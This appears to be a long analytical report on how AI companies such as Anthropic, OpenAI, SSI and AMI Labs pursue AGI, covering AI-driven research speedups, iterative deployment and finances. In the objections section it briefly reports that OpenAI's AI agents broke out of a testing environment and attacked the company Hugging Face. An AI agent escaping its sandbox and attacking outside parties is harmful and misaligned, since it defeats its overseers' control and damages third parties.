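Cotra's answer depends heavily on the total speedup she starts from. If software and computation normally contribute equally to progress, doubling the total rate requires software to improve three times as fast and labour to grow ninefold. A total speedup of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, requires software to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour to grow about threefold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold, close to her estimate. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls, and METR considers it very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

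Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But ε is positive only if the pace keeps rising as models improve, and a doubling in speed doesn't by itself show that. If AI gave researchers one large boost that then stopped growing, progress would still be exponential, at a faster rate. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

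#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution could plausibly explain the increase. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

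On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with access to the redacted evidence, and does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

### Activity and progress at OpenAI

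OpenAI reports that its agents' average success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled to 46% between March and October. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have trouble planning experiments and judging research, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

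The agents' working time has grown much faster than their success rate. It rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the industry since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and sets of models differ, but the elevenfold rise in activity has come with progress only about 17% faster. This is the gap between code and research that Kwa described. OpenAI wrote in September that progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

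OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computation. If a team does as well with agents and 60% of its people as it does with all its people and no agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the tenfold speedup Cotra infers for Anthropic. Some staff may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, which would make the true figure higher. Colleagues also supply judgment that agents can't yet replace.

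That judgment still seems to be the main human contribution. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models struggled to invent a good training method. But pretraining researchers said they had developed some of their solutions together with the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another still considered himself the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last. If people lose that advantage, one of the last limits on the speedup will disappear, and the supply of computation and the time needed to train each model will matter more.

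## Companies that release useful systems step by step

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems to the public and learning from their use. Most large AI companies now work this way to some degree. The practice fits the belief that AGI will be one in a long series of useful systems, with each release helping a company and its customers prepare for the next. Fortune (2024) compared two scales of progress that assume AGI will develop in stages rather than appear all at once. OpenAI's has five steps and includes AI that can do the work of an organisation, while Google DeepMind's runs from "emerging" to "superhuman".

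### How OpenAI's view changed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company feared misuse, such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. In May OpenAI adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions at intervals while outside partners studied the largest ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits.

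OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for a version half its size. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know of every case.

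OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT. It described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and argued that a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one. But OpenAI also expected the last part of the transition to go fast, especially if AGI could speed up its own development. The company said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

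OpenAI described the change most clearly in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, all a company could do was practise for that moment, by treating current systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for, as OpenAI said it had done when it withheld GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

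Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. The 2019 documents support him, because in them OpenAI justified the delay by citing the risk of spam and fake news and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The company had also adopted the idea of a continuum at least two years before the 2025 statement.

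OpenAI's default approach to releasing models has changed since 2019, when the public had to wait while partners studied the larger versions. Public use is now one of the company's main ways of studying a model.

### The reasons for releasing early

OpenAI's first reason for releasing systems step by step is that nobody can predict everything that will go wrong. The company tests models before release, but it also wants to see how people use and misuse them, and to use that evidence to design the next safeguards.

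Its second reason is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, from the time of GPT-4, argued that people contribute more to decisions about AI once they have used it themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the thinking is that both the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence and political problems such as unemployment are easier to prepare for when change is gradual and people have actual AIs to think about.

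A third reason, which OpenAI does not give in its safety statements, is that revenue from current products pays for future models. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $31 billion higher than in the same months of 2025. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

The first two reasons depend on progress being fairly continuous. Experience with one model helps with the next only if the two are similar, and OpenAI cautions that lessons from one training method may not carry over to another. If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a brain-like method that looks unimpressive until late, companies may learn little about controlling it from years of experience with chatbots. Revenue would still be useful, because a company could spend it on whatever method worked.

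### Objections to early release

Critics say that each release speeds up the race between companies, because it shows rivals what is possible and attracts investors. If they are right, society gets more warning of what is coming but less time to prepare. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment in 2023. Two years later it acknowledged that ChatGPT had divided AI researchers between those who expected sudden progress and saw the release as bad for safety, and those who expected gradual progress and saw it as a chance to learn. Nobody knows how quickly a rival would have released a similar product, so it is hard to say who was right.

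Another objection is that the theory is convenient for OpenAI, since learning from use fits its commercial strategy well, as The Decoder notes. This motive does not make the theory wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the company ever holds models back when that costs money. It has done so at least a few times. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In the summer of 2026 the company also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, after its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

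But holding back one model slows a company less than it seems. In August, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and restricted work on it. Over the next week, the number of processors used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

The most serious objection is that the strongest models are no longer the ones the public uses. METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models better than any released one. People can't adapt to systems they have never seen, and a company can't learn from public use about dangers that arise before release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the Hugging Face attack came from agents that had broken out of a testing environment.

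OpenAI has partly responded by learning from its own staff's use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes giving a few employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This is iterative deployment on a small scale. It preserves the first reason for the practice but not the second, because the rest of society learns what happened only if the company publishes it.

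### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI releases products step by step while also preparing for a sudden acceleration. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed to build an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The second system would handle whole research projects on its own.

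In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress toward the second, which now has a target date of March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. But the agents still needed a lot of steering, even on shorter tasks. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

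This goal is compatible with iterative deployment, which governs what a company releases, not how fast its internal research goes. If a company released a model every six months and AI made its research ten times as fast, each release would contain five years of progress at the old rate, and customers would see a much larger jump between models. To keep the steps as small as before, the company would have to release a model every two or three weeks, which would leave almost no time to learn from one before releasing the next.

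OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this argument circular, since the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument makes sense if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway, because defenders then have to keep up. But it is much weaker if the leading developers slow down together, and Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

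### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's main American competitors also sell their current systems while developing stronger ones. Their leaders differ more on what AGI still requires and on whether AI will speed up its own development.

| Company | Main products | What its leaders say about the path to AGI | What they say about AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, mainly for businesses | Mostly more computation, data and training | They expect a large speedup and are planning for it |
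| Google DeepMind | Gemini, throughout Google's products | Perhaps one or two more breakthroughs | It already helps, but may still need people |
| Meta | Social media paid for by advertising, with Muse models as assistants | Superintelligence is "in sight" | It has begun, slowly |
| Microsoft | Office software and cloud computing, with Copilot assistants | AGI milestones matter less than economic growth | It is possible and dangerous |

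Anthropic depends most on acceleration. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus, called an S-1, and answer to US regulators for its contents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

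Yet Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down. In a September 12 essay quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, whatever the business pressure, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise will conflict with the company's plan if safety work takes longer than rivals are willing to wait.

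Google DeepMind has the most specific evidence from an earlier stage of the self-improvement loop. In May 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini proposes and tests changes to programs, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Hassabis, who lists more missing breakthroughs than Amodei does, said at Davos in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether self-improvement could work without human involvement. Google's advertising and cloud businesses earn money even if the company is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

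Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly. Meta develops both LLMs and alternatives to them. It released the language model Muse Wonder in October 2026, the same month its researchers published RoboJEPA. The company can therefore sell LLMs without being certain they lead to AGI.

Microsoft is the least inclined to treat AGI as an event. In early 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested watching for economic growth of 10% a year instead. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI around that time reportedly required AGI to be able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Later that year, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's own AI development, asked how anyone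 could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. Microsoft earns money from other developers' models as well as its own, so it has less reason than Anthropic to stake its business on being first.

### Whether the spending needs extraordinary progress

In a late 2025 scenario essay, the publisher O'Reilly argued that the companies were making different bets. In one scenario, AI transforms the whole economy within a decade. In the other, AI is a "normal technology" that matters a great deal but takes decades to spread. O'Reilly wrote that OpenAI was building far more computing capacity than it could pay for, which would make sense only in the first scenario, while Anthropic and Google had "robust strategies" that would do well in either.

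OpenAI's spending commitments were far larger than its revenue. In November 2025 Altman put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Augment Pulse, a market newsletter, cites a report that OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was roughly $5.7 billion, or about $23 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI would need nearly eight times as much to cover the average commitment, before paying its staff. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, answered doubts about its revenue and user targets by describing a "vertical wall of demand", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Outsiders can't check this yet because OpenAI's own filing for a share sale, made in June 2026, is confidential (PitchBook, 2026).

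Anthropic's S-1 allows a better test. Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and the amended filing of November 2 put the exact figure at $16.96 billion. These are the main figures, mostly as given by The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026):

| Anthropic in 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
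| Revenue, July to September | 16.96 |
| Revenue for a full year at that pace | 67.8 |
| Operating loss, July to September | 0.57 |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | 131.8 |
| Commitments due within 12 months | 69.8 |
| All commitments for purchases and leases | 895.4 |

Of the company's $104 billion net loss for the nine months, $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The operating loss, which was close to zero, is a better guide to the business. Anthropic had made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the previous quarter. It blamed the return to a loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had rented at short notice and at high prices, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127%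 Revenue Growth* reports.

These figures weaken one assumption in O'Reilly's essay, that ordinary business could not grow fast enough to pay for such commitments. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was 13 times that of a year earlier, without the whole economy being transformed. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the past year. If OpenAI grew even eightfold over several years, it could cover the average commitment from sales. However, the two companies compete for many of the same customers, so Anthropic's growth doesn't show that both can grow enough.

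The figures also weaken the contrast between a reckless OpenAI and a prudent Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. They run until 2045 and average about $47 billion a year, which is less than a year's revenue at that pace, but the $69.8 billion due in the first year is slightly more. One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

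Anthropic can meet these bills for a while even if growth stops. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to six technology companies raised another $26 billion. Together with its existing cash, that is more than three times what it owes in the first 12 months. Four of the six buyers, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, design or make AI chips, so some of their money may come back to them as orders. O'Reilly lists such circular financing as a sign of a bubble and strong revenue growth as a sign of a lasting business, and Anthropic shows both.

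Investors are counting on rapid growth. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to seven times its present pace and about equal to the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the stock market valued it at about twice the mid-2026 figure. Revenue growth on that scale would be extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, but it could come from offices adopting existing tools, without an intelligence explosion.

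So O'Reilly is right that the spending needs something extraordinary to pay for it, but that could be either fast adoption or fast technical progress. The greatest danger for these companies is that the best models level off while cheaper ones catch up. Customers would then have little reason to pay high prices, and the companies would still have to meet their spending commitments. This may be why Anthropic tells investors that it has to close the loop, although O'Reilly counted it among the companies that act as if they believe AI is a normal technology.

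### Whether Chinese companies put applications first

O'Reilly's essay also suggests that China is betting on normal technology instead of racing for AGI. It points to cheap and efficient models, industrial capacity and clear markets, and reports that Chinese investors were much more interested in robotics than in consumer or office software. Government policy fits this description. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

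The models themselves have spread widely too, partly because anyone can download many of them. Mowshowitz noted with surprise that in October 2026 Microsoft released a model built on Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

But leaders of some of the most important Chinese developers say they are aiming for AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that it was putting research ahead of applications. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point for superintelligence. He described three stages of AI, ending with AI that improves itself. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. It sells applications and cloud services in the meantime, much as Google does.

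Cheap models are also weak evidence about what a company believes. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Liang named this, not money, as DeepSeek's main problem. A company that wants AGI but lacks chips has to make its models efficient, and one that wants to sell inexpensive applications would do the same. If the chip shortage ended, companies that cared mainly about applications would use the extra chips to serve customers, while those that cared mainly about AGI would put many of them into larger training runs and automated research.

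The claim therefore fits China's industrial policy better than its leading AI developers. It also overstates the contrast with the United States, where Microsoft plays down AGI and even the companies that talk about it most depend on selling applications.

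## Companies that bet on a leap or on another architecture

Some young AI research companies have raised a billion dollars or more before selling anything. They hope to find a technical breakthrough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have missed, and to look for customers afterwards. Investors call these companies neolabs.

Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded within two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Under 35% of them (at most ten) had a commercial offering, and just over half had published any code. Other counts use different criteria. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve labs with nothing to sell that had raised more than $29 billion. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by Radical Ventures, an investment firm with its own money in the sector,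 counts over 40 neolabs and $40 billion.

Their investors argue that the race to release products leaves researchers at large companies little room to work on anything but LLMs. in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026) quotes Elise Stern of Eurazeo, a backer of LeCun's company AMI Labs, who thinks founders from the leading labs have a unique view of what works at scale and what those labs leave behind. That is plausible, but large companies haven't dropped the alternatives, since Meta published RoboJEPA about eleven months after LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving.

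### Two separate bets

A neolab may be betting that the decisive advance will come suddenly, or that it will come from something other than LLMs. Either bet can succeed without the other. LeCun makes only the second bet. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that AGI would not be an event and that progress would be gradual.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, comes closer to betting only on a leap. At his company, Discovery Loop, AI agents propose experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones, starting with machine learning itself. An intelligence explosion would suit this plan even if LLMs drove it. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and that its agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement to its models and infrastructure. LeCun is one of its investors.

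A company's release decisions also affect how sudden its progress looks. If its models improved a little every month in private and it released only the last one, the public would see a leap where its researchers had seen gradual improvement.

| Company | Founder | Does it count on a sudden step? | Does it depend on something other than LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | The public would see one under its original plan | Probably, but its method is secret |
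| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | No | Yes |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Unclear | Yes, on learning from experience instead of human data |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | No | Yes, but it can succeed even if LLMs reach AGI |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | No | No |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | Partly, since it wants AI to speed up AI research | Apparently not |

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

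Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It calls this a straight shot, meaning that it plans to release no other products first. The company argues that this approach protects its safety work and its progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one at OpenAI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

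In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued both for and against staying out of the market until the research is ready. He said that staying out spares a company the difficult trade-offs of competing, but that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI, because seeing it work affects people in a way that reading about it does not. When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change if superintelligence turned out to be far away, or because he sees a lot of value in people having the best AI.

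He also said that over the previous year he had come to attach more importance to companies deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become, so somebody has to show them. This change of mind, he added, might affect SSI's plans.

Patel also objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what to release first. He thus conceded part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. A slow release limits how many people a failure affects, but if the first system is already close to superintelligent, nobody will have had practice with weaker versions.

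Sutskever imagines superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who learns each job after starting it. Such a system would be even harder to test, because tests before release would cover what it could do on its first day but not how it had changed after a year in a hospital or a bank. SSI would have to learn to supervise a changing system without ever having supervised a fixed one in public use.

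### Nvidia's investment

Sutskever said in July 2026, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (SSI and NVIDIA, 2026), a press release about Nvidia's investment in SSI, includes the quote. Access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of computers, is supposed to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The companies did not state the size of the investment, but Xataka and other outlets put it at $5 billion.

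Reports differ on how much SSI has raised in total. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, whereas Singh, again citing *The Economist*, gives $8 billion. The higher figure fits the known rounds better. SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, and Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in November 2025. Nvidia's $5 billion brings the total to $8 billion.

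Xataka infers from the size of Nvidia's investment that the company was reasonably certain SSI's research was leading somewhere. Nvidia did see work that SSI has shown to hardly anyone. But as Globes points out, Nvidia will probably get much of the money back when SSI buys its processors. It has also invested in Ineffable Intelligence and in Flapping Airplanes, a neolab that wants to train AI with far less data. Nvidia gains if any of these companies goes on to buy a lot of chips, so it can invest in them without knowing which one is right.

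### The rumours of August 2026

A few weeks later, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model, though none came from SSI. Early in August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release a model that month. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year, but did not name the model. 机器之心 reports that Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news, then described a breakthrough in continual learning at a company outside the leading group, while admitting that he had heard only unverified rumours.

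Globes put these hints together and reported that SSI had apparently built a model that updates its weights while processing text. Its most specific evidence was a post by an unnamed researcher in Toronto, who had tried a model from an anonymous company and found that its answers reflected everything the researcher had written in 15 years. The researcher didn't say the model came from SSI. Updating weights might produce this result, but so might a very long context or good document retrieval.

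SSI released nothing in August and had still not released a model or any other product by early December. The claim that it has solved continual learning therefore remains a rumour, spread partly by people who would profit if it were true.

### AMI Labs

According to Dina, LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product and gave no date for its first world model. AMI aims to use LeCun's joint-embedding approach to build systems that understand the physical world, remember past events and plan.

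AMI intends to sell to manufacturers, biomedical companies, robotics companies and others with a lot of data, according to The News. It hopes to later build a "universal world model" as the basis for a generally intelligent system. Selling to industrial customers first would let AMI earn money long before it reaches AGI. A model that predicts how a chemical plant will respond to a change in temperature is worth paying for even if it can predict nothing else. These customers could also supply recordings of actions and their results, which RoboJEPA needed more of. But AMI could become a consulting business that builds a separate model for each customer and never builds the universal one.

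If AMI's method works, Meta could also use it, with far more computing power than AMI has. LeCun has long argued for publishing research openly, and the two largest tests of joint-embedding models on robots, V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, came from Meta.

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a median forecast of June 2039 for AMI's first frontier model, defined as one of the five best. FutureSearch acknowledges that this standard doesn't suit AMI, because the usual rankings test language models. Self-driving cars and robots, the examples LeCun usually gives, would make a better test. He answered with them when Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports.

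### Ineffable Intelligence, World Labs and Thinking Machines

David Silver, who argued alongside Sutton that AI should learn from experience, left Google DeepMind to build AI of this kind at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in its first round, which FutureSearch calls the largest such round in European history. The investors included a British government fund, Google, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Sequoia.

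Silver's strongest evidence is still AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, where the rules provide a perfect simulation and an unambiguous reward. Most real problems lack both, so Ineffable will have to show that learning from experience works where nobody can write down the rules. The company has no product and, like SSI, puts research before revenue.

World Labs was early to market with a different kind of AI model. Its co-founders in 2024 included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start modern deep learning. Its first product, Marble, came out in November 2025 and turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene that the user can explore and edit. World Labs sells subscriptions, and its main customers include makers of games, films and simulations. In February 2026 it raised another $1 billion,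 including $200 million from the design software company Autodesk.

Marble mostly generates the shape and look of a place. It doesn't predict what will happen when someone acts there, which LeCun considers the essential part of a world model. Sales of Marble are therefore evidence of demand for generated scenes, but almost no evidence for or against claim (c), that AGI needs a system with a different learning principle.

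Thinking Machines is funded like a neolab but is betting on neither a leap nor another architecture. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. That July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, in what Fortune (2026) calls the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. It earns money from Tinker, a service it launched in October 2025 for customising language models. It has since built its own LLMs. The first, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters and debuted in 13th place among roughly a hundred models on a widely used index, according to FutureSearch. The company has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing capacity from early 2027, more than FutureSearch expects any other neolab it studied to have by the end of 2028.

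Its main trouble has been keeping people. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in 2025. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that another, Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026 with the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph.

### Searching for years without revenue

Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. SSI's $8 billion would allow it to spend $1.6 billion a year for five years, or $400 million a year for 20. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was already spending an estimated $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. All the money SSI has raised would cover about six weeks of the payments that Anthropic has committed to make within a year.

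Sutskever replied that the gap in research is much smaller than the gap between these totals. Companies with products use much of their computing power to serve customers, need engineers and salespeople, and divide their research among many projects. New ideas have also needed little computing power in the past. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

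This is a good argument about finding an idea, but Sutskever accepts that building the best possible system takes much more computing power. His deal with Nvidia suggests that SSI has reached the stage of building one, or believes it has. FutureSearch expects SSI to have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for ten gigawatts, about 34 times as much.

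SSI also gives up most of what it could learn from users. When some OpenAI staff tried a model built for long tasks, they found failures that the company's tests had missed. SSI has only about 50 employees, so an internal trial there would cover far fewer kinds of work. Feedback matters even more for a system that is supposed to learn on the job, because its makers need to see what it learns from people who are careless, mistaken or dishonest.

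A company without a product can still face pressure from its investors. When asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself". In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, Zvi Mowshowitz jokes that having no revenue is safer because nobody can then judge the company by it. But by August 2026, Globes was reporting estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

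### Whether rivals could copy a breakthrough

Patel suggested that releasing a breakthrough would show everyone else how to build it. Sutskever thought rivals would learn only that something different was possible, "and that is information", and would then try to work out how. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI presented o1. A rival with 34 times SSI's computing power might catch up with SSI and quickly overtake it.

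Sutskever expects competition to push prices down, as it has with earlier models, and companies to specialise. One company might spend so much teaching its AI to handle litigation that others would not want to start from scratch. Patel objected that a system that learns like a person, and can combine what all its copies learn, could take on every job at once. Sutskever called this a valid argument and offered only his intuition that companies would specialise anyway. Specialisation could protect a small company that got a head start, but a larger one could afford to train more copies in more fields.

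A company can delay copying by keeping its methods secret. According to JNS, SSI discouraged staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and made job candidates leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. People who leave can still take ideas with them, and Gross left for Meta in 2025, after SSI had turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that Gross was the only person to go, and that the move had brought him a lot of money he could spend soon. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in SSI's work, a particular drawback for a company that promises safety.

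A company could turn larger companies' computing power to its own advantage by selling them a discovery, as Flapping Airplanes might do. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computation. If it can substantially reduce the amounts needed, its method could be valuable to companies that already operate at large scale, as Ámbito's *Neolabs* argues. But a buyer would want evidence that the method works, and the more of the method the seller reveals, the less the buyer needs to pay for.

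Investors can back neolabs without expecting LLMs to level off, because they don't have to back the likeliest winner. FutureSearch argues the opposite, on the grounds that the neolabs' disadvantages would let OpenAI or Anthropic build superintelligence first if LLMs kept improving. But suppose a fund gave SSI a 5% chance of becoming worth $2 trillion and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing. The company would then be worth $100 billion to the fund, about three times its 2025 valuation of $32 billion, even if the fund was almost sure that someone else would win. The billions invested in neolabs show that investors give other methods some chance, but not that they consider LLMs a dead end.

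### What would count as success

| Company | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A system that learns an unfamiliar job as fast as a person and stays safe as it changes | LLMs get there first, or SSI ends up selling an ordinary chatbot |
| AMI Labs | A machine that learns to drive or do a new chore in tens of hours | Robots based on language models learn as quickly from the same recordings |
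| Ineffable Intelligence | Useful discoveries in a field without fixed rules or human examples | Good results only in games and simulations |
| World Labs | Generated scenes realistic enough to train robots that then work in real places | Larger companies' video generators do the same for less |
| Thinking Machines | A profitable business, or a model among the best | Researchers keep leaving and customers prefer larger companies' models |

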